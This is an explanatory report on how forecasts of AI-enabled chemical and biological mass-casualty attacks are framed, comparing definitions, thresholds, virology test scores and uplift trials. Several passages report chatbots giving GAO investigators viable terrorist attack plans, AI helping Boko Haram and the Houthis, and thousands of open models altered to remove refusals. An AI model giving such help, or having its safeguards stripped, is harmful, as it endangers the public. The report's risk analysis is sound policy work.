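# Forecasting when AI will enable chemical or biological mass-casualty attacks: how the question is framed and how useful the answers are

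## Background: who makes these forecasts and what they forecast

Several research groups publish forecasts of AI-enabled attacks with chemical or biological weapons. An attack is AI-enabled if help from an AI system affects whether it happens, whether it succeeds or how much harm it does. How anyone could establish that effect afterwards is disputed. Most of the forecasts concern large language models (LLMs), which are general systems trained on text, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Some also cover biological AI models, which are trained on biological data and which scientists use for tasks such as designing proteins. Chemical and biological weapons often appear in the literature under the label CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

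The simplest version of the question is "when will AI enable weapons of mass destruction?" The word "enable" could mean that a model has a dangerous ability, that people can use that ability, or that an attack has happened. These events may be years apart.

Forecasts of ability are the easiest to settle. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, asked in *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* whether OpenAI would report by the end of 2025 that one of its systems rated "High" or above for CBRN risk before safeguards. OpenAI's own statement decides the answer, so no laboratory test is needed. The site at one point showed a 10% chance. A 2025 post by an individual forecaster, *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, also estimates when AI reaches certain abilities. The forecaster thought models could already help experts acquire and deploy biological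 weapons, and expected them to be able to help novices do so by late 2025.

Even if a model has the ability, people may not be able to use it, because the company can train the model to refuse or keep it from the public. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, trail closed ones by about six months and are much harder to safeguard. People with access to a model may still lack the knowledge to use it. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the writer, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the results.

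An attack also takes someone who wants to kill many people and goes through with it. Such people are rare, and few of them are biologists. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. Yet the same article points out that the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. A forecast of when AI will make people able to carry out an attack is therefore a poor guide to when an attack will happen, if one ever does.

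### Weapons and attackers

A chemical weapon uses a synthesised substance, such as a nerve agent. A biological weapon uses a virus, a bacterium, a fungus or a toxin from a living organism, according to Enikos.gr's summary of a *New York Times* analysis. For a forecaster, the most important difference between agents is whether they spread from person to person. Chemicals and toxins such as ricin do not, so the death toll depends on how much the attackers make and how well they release it. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway. According to Transformer, a more effective release could have killed hundreds, perhaps thousands. A small quantity of a contagious virus could start an epidemic, or the outbreak could die out after a few cases, and the forecaster has to estimate the probability of each. A question about "biological attacks" that does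 not specify the agents covers both a ricin poisoning and a pandemic.

AI could help novices do what experts can already do, or it could help experts do something new. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that drew on 272 experts, lists both possibilities under a single heading, but they affect a forecast differently. Because there are so many novices, a small rise in the share who could make a known pathogen adds many potential attackers. Helping experts adds fewer, but a new agent with no treatment could kill far more people. Chatbots suit novices because they gather scattered knowledge and help with troubleshooting, whereas designing new organisms requires specialised biological models that confuse most outsiders. Novices may eventually be able to use those models too. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told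 Transformer that he expects people to send biology questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language.

Specialists disagree about which potential attackers deserve more worry. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London described AI as an amplifier of existing expertise in a Guardian report relayed by the Romanian news site Digi24 (*Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*). Experts in that report saw the more immediate danger in organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. One of the most detailed quantitative forecasts, Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), instead models individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. It leaves anthrax and state programmes for separate analysis. Quoting its result as "the risk of AI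 bioweapons" therefore leaves out the organisations that the Guardian's experts found more worrying.

### The groups

Righetti wrote that forecast at GovAI, a London-based non-profit that studies AI policy. Its threat-modelling team, which Righetti started and John Halstead now leads, works out how an AI ability would affect the risk of an attack. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy among the year's funders. According to an older, undated statement of its funding policy, GovAI did not accept donations from for-profit organisations at the time. It does work closely with AI companies, and in 2025 it made advising them on their safety frameworks a priority.

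The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) collects forecasts from panels. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers from FRI and GovAI recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They asked for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and how better AI would change it. That threshold suits a contagious agent but not a nerve agent. Most of the specialists held a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, according to FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. FRI also runs LEAP, a repeated survey about AI in general. In the May and June 2026 round, summarised in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), FRI asked about AI-driven events of any kind that kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion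 of damage by the end of 2050.

FRI also helped run a forecasting survey for Righetti's report. The two bodies of work share people and methods, so agreement between their figures is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

RAND, a large American research organisation, has published differing findings on whether LLMs increase the risk of attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a RAND experiment in which teams planned attacks with and without an LLM from an earlier generation, and the plans showed no statistically significant difference in viability. In December 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, also writing for RAND, concluded that current models do increase the risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites their paper as a reason to expect more severe attacks. RAND also ran a public forecasting site, which is now a read-only archive.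 One of its last questions, about a state-backed AI cyber-attack, drew 327 forecasts from 67 people (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption*, 2025).

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper and others, in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, analysts imagine that a disaster has happened and work out how it came about. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur. Opinion surveys are another source of forecasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 national security experts and was produced with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

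Forecasters depend on other organisations for evidence about the models. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, helps write tests of what models can do in biology. Active Site ran a randomised controlled trial, which assigned people by chance to work with or without AI. The trial measured uplift, which is how much better people perform with AI than with other tools. Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) about the trial in August 2025, and FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares the forecasters' predictions with the outcome. Governments have their own testers, mainly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Belfer Center, both treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern.

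### How to read the numbers

A probability forecast replaces words such as "likely" with a number. Righetti's central estimate is a 0.15% chance that lone attackers cause an epidemic in any one year. The estimate rises to about 1% if AI gives enough help with laboratory work and planning and nobody adds safeguards. If these annual chances stayed constant, the chance over a decade would be about 1.5% in the first case and nearly 10% in the second.

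Righetti reports each estimate as a median with a 90% range. For the 0.15% estimate, the range is 0.02% to 1.4%, with a 5% chance that the true value is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher. The top of the range is seventy times the bottom and exceeds the median for a world with much more capable AI, so the uncertainty about today's risk is at least as large as the estimated change due to AI.

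The median of a survey is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked. If five forecasters say 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.2% and the average is almost 1.3%. If the highest answer were 50% instead of 5%, the median would still be 0.2%. Ranges can also mislead. In a chart from the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on its biosecurity survey, the bars show how precisely the sample estimates the median expert's answer, not how unsure each expert was about an epidemic, so a bar can be short even when individual experts are very unsure.

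Forecasters like to begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but there are almost no epidemics deliberately caused by terrorists to count. Suppose that fifty years passed without one. The probability of that would be 93% if the true chance were 0.15% a year and 61% if it were 1% a year, so the quiet years would favour the lower figure only slightly. History does give some grounds for a low starting estimate. Hummel (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, finds that terrorists since 9/11 have only experimented with crude weapons of low lethality. But Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, warn of what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience, which is an obvious concern with a technology that changes who can do what.

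Where there are no counts to work from, the studies rely on the judgement of two groups. Subject experts know the laboratory work but may have little practice with probabilities. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate predictions in tournaments, and few of them know virology. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure that combines the two groups' skills. Experts do practice exercises and then give a best guess and a range for each quantity, and superforecasters question their reasons in a discussion. The procedure aims to reduce overconfidence, but the estimates still cannot be checked against past attacks because there are too few.

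### Why anyone wants a forecast

Defences take time to build. To make a model resist misuse, an AI company has to train it to refuse harmful requests and set up monitoring of users. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the best current refusal training usually takes more than a million hours of computing on specialised chips. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences requires agreed lists of those sequences and the cooperation of many DNA suppliers. Laws have to be drafted, passed and brought into force. If a measure takes two years to put in place, a warning one year ahead comes too late. With open-weight models, it may be impossible to fix the problem afterwards, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

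Casper points out that acting early to tighten limits would also hinder researchers, because a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help with harmful work. Righetti presents risk estimates as a way to weigh this drawback against the benefit before a company releases a system.

### Where things stood in late 2026

News reports up to late November 2026 included no confirmed AI-enabled chemical or biological attack with mass casualties. Casper said in October that no major incident of either kind had happened. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a weapons project or released a pathogen by itself, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

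The nearest cases are ambiguous. In 2025 Indian police investigated a doctor and others who had allegedly used chatbots and AI search tools to learn about making ricin. Casper takes an Indian case of this kind as a sign that "some amount of capability is there". Digi24 reports that it is unclear whether the AI's answers contributed to the alleged plot. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, described five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had sought its help with potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. One involved adapting a bird flu virus to mammals, a subject that legitimate laboratories also study to prepare for pandemics.

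Anthropic's report is more informative about ability. The company wrote that its 2025 models had been well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, and that it "cannot make that same assurance" for current ones, as quoted in The Western Journal's *Anthropic Says It Stopped Foreign 'Bad Actors' from Using Claude AI* (2026). This statement does not show that current models can give such help, but it concerns help to experts, whereas the safeguards on the company's older models had mostly aimed at novices.

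Outside commentators still disagree about the risk. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could make it easier for terrorists to get biological weapons. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the net effect of present chatbots on biosecurity risk "relatively limited" in the analysis that Enikos.gr summarised, but expected models built for biology to have a larger effect. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* is sceptical, arguing that terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and that many of the threats analysts expect from AI remain hypothetical. Casper saw credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now", but said it is hard to name a date.

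## Which attack counts: deaths, attackers and AI's part in it

The published forecasts are about different events. Each forecaster sets their own criteria for the number of deaths, the cause of death, the attacker and AI's role, so an attack that proves one forecast right may be irrelevant to another. The table compares six definitions.

| Forecast | Event | Minimum harm | Who causes it | AI's part | Period |
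|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | Human-caused epidemic | More than 100,000 deaths | Anyone | Not in the definition; experts compare scenarios | 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, survey on the laboratory trial | Human-caused disease outbreak | 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Anyone, on purpose or by accident | Not in the definition; forecasters compare trial results | 2028 |
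| Righetti | Epidemic that lone attackers start | More than 10,000 excess deaths within three years | One to five people who mean harm and take no orders from a group or state | Not in the definition; the model compares levels of AI ability | Any one year |
| Belfer Center | AI-enabled terrorist attack | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Terrorists | Required | None |
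| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP | AI-driven event of any kind | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Anyone, or a malfunction | Required | To the end of 2050 |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Catastrophe from any of 24 AI risks | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Depends on the risk | Required | Late 2025 to late 2030 |

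### Deaths and money

The death thresholds in the table run from 50 to one million, but the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has also asked about much larger events. Its 2022 tournament on existential risk, which had 169 forecasters, included questions about events that kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. FRI's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* discusses these questions. The LEAP survey used a threshold as high as 10% of humanity, for AI catastrophes of any kind.

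The Belfer Center's low threshold comes from legislation. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that certain laws on frontier AI (the most capable models) use some of the same figures to define a "critical incident" or "critical risk". A government that regulates AI companies wants to hear about a dangerous event long before deaths reach the scale of an epidemic. Low thresholds also allow forecasts to be checked sooner, because small attacks are more common than huge ones.

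The argument for a high threshold is that the largest events account for most of the expected deaths. Righetti estimates that an engineered epidemic, if it took off, would kill about 2.5 million people, as many as 50,000 attacks with fifty deaths each. His range is 100,000 to 10 million, so raising his threshold from 10,000 deaths to FRI's 100,000 would probably exclude few of the epidemics he has in mind. Most events between the Belfer Center's threshold of 50 deaths and FRI's 100,000, however, are not epidemics.

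A low threshold also includes events that have nothing to do with weapons. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel what would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the most common answers were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems came next, and deliberate weaponisation of AI and transport accidents ranked lower. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%, but that figure mostly reflects the risk of cyberattacks and infrastructure failures rather than bioterrorism.

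Four of the six definitions accept financial damage in place of deaths. Dividing the financial threshold by the death threshold gives $100,000 per death in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, $10 million in FRI's later survey, $20 million in the Belfer Center's definition (which counts serious injuries as well) and $2 billion in LEAP. None of these ratios is offered as the value of a life. The lower the ratio, the more likely an event is to meet the financial threshold first. In LEAP, an attack would nearly always reach 50 deaths before it did $100 billion of damage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an event would probably meet the financial threshold first, so a nerve agent attack that kills 20,000 people may not count as a catastrophe, although a cyberattack that kills nobody and does $101 billion of damage would.

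*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the levels on its scale may not match across types of harm, and that experts may have concentrated on one type, for instance because money is easier to quantify. Its estimates for "weapons and cyberattacks" therefore cannot be read as the chance of a million deaths. FRI's trillion-dollar alternative is less of a problem, since an epidemic that kills 100,000 people would do enormous economic damage anyway, but it could still include an outbreak that governments stopped early at great expense.

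### The weapon

The first three definitions in the table exclude chemical weapons because they require an "epidemic" or "outbreak". The other three include chemical attacks but combine them with cyberattacks and much else. Older forecasts also pooled weapons. In the 2005 Lugar survey, which Righetti mentions, experts estimated the likelihood of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack over the next five years. A pooled estimate does not show how much of the risk is chemical, which matters because AI might help with one kind of weapon years before it helps with another.

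Some writers think the focus on these weapons is too narrow. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, urges AI companies to give conventional threats similar importance to CBRN threats. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* provides recent evidence for this view. It reports that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including bombings meant to cause mass casualties. If the first AI-enabled attack to kill more than fifty people is a bombing, LEAP will count it, but it will not affect any forecast about epidemics.

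### Attackers and intent

Righetti has the narrowest definition of an attacker. His report defines a "lone wolf" as one person or a group of up to five, aiming to cause harm without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. A lone wolf may share an organisation's ideology, so Omar Mateen, who had jihadist motives but no formal links with Islamic State, qualifies. The definition excludes Aum Shinrikyo because more than five of its members worked on weapons.

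Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, which leaves the most room for AI to make a difference. This is a sensible way to look for AI's effect, but it makes the result hard to apply to other attackers. His central estimate rises about sevenfold if AI can coach novices in laboratory work and planning. Aum Shinrikyo spent around $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction and could recruit scientists, so there is no reason to expect the same increase for a group like that. Righetti suggests treating his figure as a lower bound for the total biological risk.

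Focusing on one type of attacker has misled governments before. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, senior officials in the Bush administration were so preoccupied with state sponsors of terrorism that they discounted al-Qaeda. Homeland Security News Wire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* recounts that the United States then invaded Iraq in 2003 on the false assumption that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and might pass them to al-Qaeda.

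Righetti restricts who the attacker can be, but FRI accepts any human cause. According to a note in FRI's later survey, "human-caused" covers accidents such as laboratory leaks as well as intentional releases. The 2025 study used the same term, probably in the same sense. A good reason to include accidents is that if AI allows many more people to work with viruses, some of them will make mistakes, and the resulting deaths matter as much as deaths from attacks. Counting both also means the judges don't have to determine what someone in a laboratory intended. But the resulting estimate covers more than the risk of an attack, so press reports that call it the risk of "AI bioweapons" are inaccurate.

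FRI's 2022 tournament had separate questions on laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons, and it collected separate predictions for state and non-state attackers. This gives a cleaner estimate of each risk but makes the questions harder to settle. After a real epidemic, the people judging the outcome would need to know whether the pathogen came from a laboratory, whether someone released it on purpose, and who that person worked for.

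### Three past events

None of the following events involved AI. They can still test the other parts of each definition.

Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 14 people, is the best-known chemical attack by terrorists, yet it fails nearly every definition in the table. It caused no epidemic, so it doesn't count under either FRI survey on biology. It fails Righetti's definition on the weapon, the death toll and the size of the group. It also falls short of LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, which excludes injuries. The Belfer Center's definition of a "major" attack requires more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, so the result depends on how many survivors' injuries count as serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has a lower level of harm, "substantial", for 1 to 99 casualties. If "casualties" means deaths, that level includes both the Tokyo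 attack and an accident that kills one person.

The attack would have had to kill more than seven thousand times as many people to reach 100,000 deaths. Sarin is not contagious, so even a better-executed release would have fallen far short. A threshold of 100,000 deaths therefore excludes nearly all conceivable chemical attacks by terrorists, including ones that would be among the worst terrorist attacks in history. An AI system could make nerve agents much easier to produce without changing FRI's epidemic forecasts at all.

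Righetti treats Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, as an example of a lone wolf, but the letters do not meet his definition of an epidemic because anthrax does not spread between people and five deaths are far too few. They also fall short of the 50 deaths that LEAP requires. The Belfer Center's definition would cover them if someone estimated the damage at more than $1 billion. That estimate would depend on whether it included only the cost of cleaning contaminated buildings, or also the disruption to the post and the government's later spending on biodefence.

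Yet the letters had large political effects. They went to journalists and members of Congress a few weeks after 9/11, and according to CTC Sentinel they greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet. The Breaking Defense article similarly predicts that a major AI-enabled attack could make heavy-handed regulation more likely. For a company or ministry that wants to know when the politics of AI will change, an attack with five deaths may matter as much as one with five hundred, but a threshold based on deaths will miss the smaller attack.

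COVID-19 has the reverse problem. It killed enough people to pass every death threshold in the table, but its origin remains in dispute. Righetti calls it an epidemic because he defines the word by size and contagion, not by the pathogen's origin. It would count towards his forecast only if a handful of people had released it deliberately. Under FRI's definition, a laboratory leak would count and a natural origin would not, so a prediction of a human-caused epidemic for that year still can't be scored. Such uncertainty can last for decades. Righetti lists the Russian flu of 1977 as "potentially" an accidental release, nearly half a century after it appeared.

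### Where and when

None of the six definitions specifies a country. This matters little for an epidemic, since a contagious virus crosses borders, except when counting the deaths. Righetti uses excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in normal times, to include victims who were never tested. But 10,000 excess deaths spread over three years and many countries would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation unless laboratories had identified the pathogen.

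A question about 2028 has to specify whether it counts an epidemic that begins that December and reaches its hundred-thousandth death the following spring. The deaths may also come from many small acts. Righetti cites Rhodesia, whose government killed hundreds of African nationalists with chemical and biological agents in the 1970s. The total is well above fifty, but whether a similar programme today would meet the Belfer Center's definition depends on whether the killings count as one event and whether killing by a government counts as terrorism.

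### AI's part in the attack

"AI-enabled" can mean that the attackers used AI, that AI helped them, or that the attack would not have happened without AI. Suppose three groups each kill sixty people with a toxin, the first in 2027, the second in 2029 and the third in 2033. The first group asked a chatbot some general questions and learned nothing it could not have found in a library. The second got help from AI that saved it months of failed attempts. The third could not have carried out its attack without AI. The first AI-enabled attack happened in 2027 under the first meaning, 2029 under the second and 2033 under the third, so a forecast of "by 2030" would be right under the first two meanings and wrong under the third.

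If any use of AI makes an attack AI-enabled, such attacks have been happening for years. A Homeland Security News Wire article on terrorists and AI draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in Nigeria, and reports that the group had been using leading AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, devise tactics and study failed attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software. Once search engines, maps and translation tools all run on AI, almost every attacker will have used it, so this test will become less and less informative.

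Whether AI helped is closer to what people worry about, but judging that requires a comparison with what the attackers would have managed without it. A former Boko Haram commander said in the interviews that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI provides accuracy. He was in a position to know, and his account is good evidence that AI was useful, but it doesn't show how many more people died as a result. The help may also come in many small gains. Some of what the group learned, such as how to jump defensive trenches on motorcycles, looks harmless by itself, but the article's author argues that many such gains add up to a more effective organisation. CSIS likewise expects the effect of AI to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". If that is correct, AI could cause a great many deaths without any single attack that people would call the first.

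The strictest meaning, that the attack would not have happened without AI, produces odd results when AI replaces a person. The same article reports that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of a software engineer to write guidance software for a rocket. If they could have hired an engineer, they would have had the software anyway, perhaps later, so AI was not necessary even though it did the engineer's work. Conversely, a single piece of advice that kept a plotter from being arrested could be decisive even if it took up only two lines in a chat log.

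Investigators may be unable to tell these cases apart. If the attackers used a closed model, the company that runs it may have records, since one safeguard Casper describes is monitoring what users type and what the model answers. If they ran an open-weight model on their own computer, no company would have records. Known cases will therefore tend to involve closed models, whatever the real proportion. Even a complete chat log would show only what the attackers read, not what they would have done without it. After the anthrax letters, doubt remained even about who the culprit was, and Righetti, writing in 2025, calls Ivins "suspected". Working out what software had contributed to the attack would have been harder than identifying the attacker.

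On present evidence, the alleged ricin plot in India would meet only the weakest meaning of AI enabling an attack, which is that the attackers used AI. The plot killed no one, so it also falls outside all six definitions, as do other failed plots and threats. A forecaster who counts only completed attacks ignores most of the available evidence about who is trying to carry them out.

### Comparing scenarios

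FRI and Righetti avoid the problem by leaving AI out of the event being forecast. FRI's forecasters first estimate the chance of any human-caused epidemic in 2028, then estimate it again assuming AI has reached a certain ability. The difference between the two answers is their estimate of AI's effect. If an epidemic occurs, nobody has to find out whether the culprit used AI in order to judge whether the forecast event happened.

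The comparison can also capture AI's contribution when no investigation could trace it to a particular epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert's answer rose from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists in a troubleshooting test. If those figures are accurate, and AI causes extra epidemics but prevents none, then over many years with AI at that level, four out of five epidemics would be due to AI, though there might be no way to tell which ones. Similarly, doctors know that smoking causes most cases of lung cancer, but they often cannot prove that it caused a particular patient's.

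FRI gives up the chance to check the part of the forecast that concerns AI. The year 2028 will happen once, with one level of AI ability, and nobody will observe how it would have gone with another. An experiment such as the Active Site trial can measure the effect of AI on laboratory tasks because it has a control group, but there is no control group for 2028. An epidemic that year would count somewhat in favour of the forecasters who gave higher probabilities, but it would not show whether AI had multiplied the risk by five or left it unchanged.

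Another problem with treating the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% as AI's effect is that it can include causes other than the help a chatbot gives an attacker. If AI beats a team of virologists by early 2026, AI has probably advanced quickly in general. Specialised biological models may be better too, and governments may be more alarmed and better prepared. An expert who imagines that world may adjust the forecast for all of this. FRI's later survey narrows the condition by asking forecasters to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial with newer models and the same tasks. That makes the assumption more concrete, but a better result in the trial would still be a sign of better AI elsewhere.

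The approach also requires someone to establish that humans caused the epidemic, and COVID-19 shows that this can be impossible for years. FRI is still right to replace a question about the attackers' use of AI with one about the origin of a virus, because biologists can study a virus's genome and its earliest cases, while there is no comparable way to study what attackers would have done without a chatbot. The approach works less well for chemical attacks, where the human cause is usually obvious and only AI's contribution is in dispute.

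The three remaining definitions require someone to judge AI's part directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* left that judgment to each expert, and its categories overlap. One covers people who use AI as a weapon, and another dangerous abilities of the AI itself. The researchers say that AI help with making a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so a reader who added the two probabilities would count the same attack twice.

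### Predicting how instead of when

The Belfer Center's pre-mortem tries to be useful without predicting when an attack will happen. It examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major attack, and it sketches two hypothetical attacks. The authors call their nine predictions falsifiable, meaning that some possible attack would prove them wrong.

Carpenter and colleagues offer a reason to begin with a pre-mortem. They argue that catastrophic harm from AI is hard to estimate mainly because analysts have not thought of many of the things that could happen, and so cannot assign probabilities to them. They propose "dark speculation", in which analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios as part of the risk analysis. A pre-mortem is a way to generate these scenarios. It can also be useful without any probability, because a developer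 who learns that a particular mistake would make an attack easier can correct the mistake straight away.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that it was not too difficult to predict how serious harm might come about, and pointed to the biological, chemical and cyber risks that AI companies and government institutes worry about. Expectations like this are hard to make falsifiable because the result depends on which attacks count. If the paper covers only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, as its summary suggests, the first attack is bound to be one of those. If it covers any terrorist attack with more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, as Casper's definition in the interview implies, a bombing or a drone attack could prove the expectation wrong. The evidence from Boko Haram makes that a real possibility.

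He also expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He argues that a developer can make a closed model very secure by combining refusal training, filters and monitoring of users, whereas removing the safeguards from an open model costs a few thousand dollars at most. He said that a search of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, turns up about 15,000 that users have altered with the aim of stopping all refusals. But only an attack with a well-safeguarded closed model would contradict him, and after an attack people would be inclined to conclude that the safeguards had been poor. To test the prediction properly, someone would have to rate the safeguards of the main models beforehand, for example at one of the government institutes that already test them. Attackers who used an open model in private might also leave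 no trace of it, so the prediction could be true without anyone knowing.

Other remarks in the interview range from untestable to easily tested. "Something's eventually going to happen" has no deadline, so it can't be proven wrong. Casper thought that an open-weight system might match the cyber abilities of the leading closed models by around Christmas 2026. Anyone can check that in January 2027 with a standard set of tests, although it concerns an ability rather than an attack.

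Even well-worded predictions about the first attack could be checked only once it had happened, and then only against that one case. If a group that nobody was watching used an open-weight model to make a chemical weapon, predictions about the model, the weapon and the attackers might come true together, because the same circumstances would explain all three. Nine correct predictions about one attack would therefore be much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than nine about separate attacks.

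## Which AI ability counts as the threshold

It may take decades to learn whether a prediction about the first attack was right, so many forecasters instead ask when AI will reach an ability that would make such an attack easier. Testers can check each new model for that ability, so forecasters may learn the answer within a year or two.

The forecaster then has to choose a level of ability, and the choice changes the date. In April 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored about twice as high as expert virologists on a written test. OpenAI still rated o3 "below the High capability threshold", in a statement BGR quotes, and first applied the High rating to a product that July. Nobody had yet run a trial of whether novices could make influenza virus with a leading model's help. A prediction of a dangerous model by June 2025 was therefore right by the test score but wrong by OpenAI's rating, and could not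 be checked against a trial.

### A score on a virology test

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test. Virologists wrote and reviewed its questions, most of which include an image. Each question describes a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and asks for the cause or a fix. Test-takers choose from a list of statements and get credit only if they select all the true ones. o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and received questions from their own specialities. According to Alvin Ånestrand's 2025 post *AI and Biological Risk*, o3 outscored 94% of them.

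The human score is low partly because the marking is strict. An expert who gets four statements right and one wrong scores nothing, so o3's doubled score does not mean it knew twice as much virology. The test is still more informative than most. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, prefers it to other biology tests because it covers tacit knowledge, which scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down. Experts have long considered the lack of this knowledge one of the main obstacles for a novice.

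Scores have kept rising. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's latest flagship model scored about 61%, three points more than GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well. The new OpenAI model also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass by exploiting shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain the result. It did worse than its predecessor on two other biology tests. SecureBio now gives the expert baseline as 21.6%. AI had passed the expert average by April 2025, so a forecast that used it as the threshold would not have captured the 17-point gain since then. FRI used a higher threshold, the score of a top team of virologists, and AI reached it much sooner than most of FRI's panel expected.

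A written test leaves out most of what an attacker has to do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives another developer's results, describes the test as a measure of knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". The test excludes explicitly hazardous material, and nobody taking it has to obtain a pathogen, grow it, release it or avoid the police. The questions also describe clearly what went wrong, but a novice at the bench may not notice the problem or may describe it too poorly to get good advice.

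Developers do not all use the same questions either. The full set has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image. The Beam developers used only the other 107, so their score can't be compared with SecureBio's. Even a well-designed virology test doesn't measure anything about nerve agents.

### A measured effect on people

A trial comes closer to the real concern because it measures what people manage to do. A forecaster could ask when AI will raise by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus. GovAI's model uses such an increase as an input. In one scenario in FRI's survey, AI helps 10% of non-experts to synthesise influenza, draws up plausible attack plans, and lets non-experts obtain certain DNA fragments 90% of the time.

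Even a threshold such as "10% more" is ambiguous. If 5% of graduates succeed without AI, it could mean that 15% succeed with AI or that 5.5% do. A threshold set as a multiple of the score without AI can be impossible to reach if the test has a maximum score. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, it set the danger level at five times the score of the group without AI. That group scored 25%, so the group with AI would have needed 125%, which no model could have achieved if the maximum were 100%. Epoch AI, whose criticism Ånestrand reports, inferred that the maximum must have been higher, and could not tell where the fivefold level came from. The group with AI scored 2.53 times as much as the other, or about 63%.

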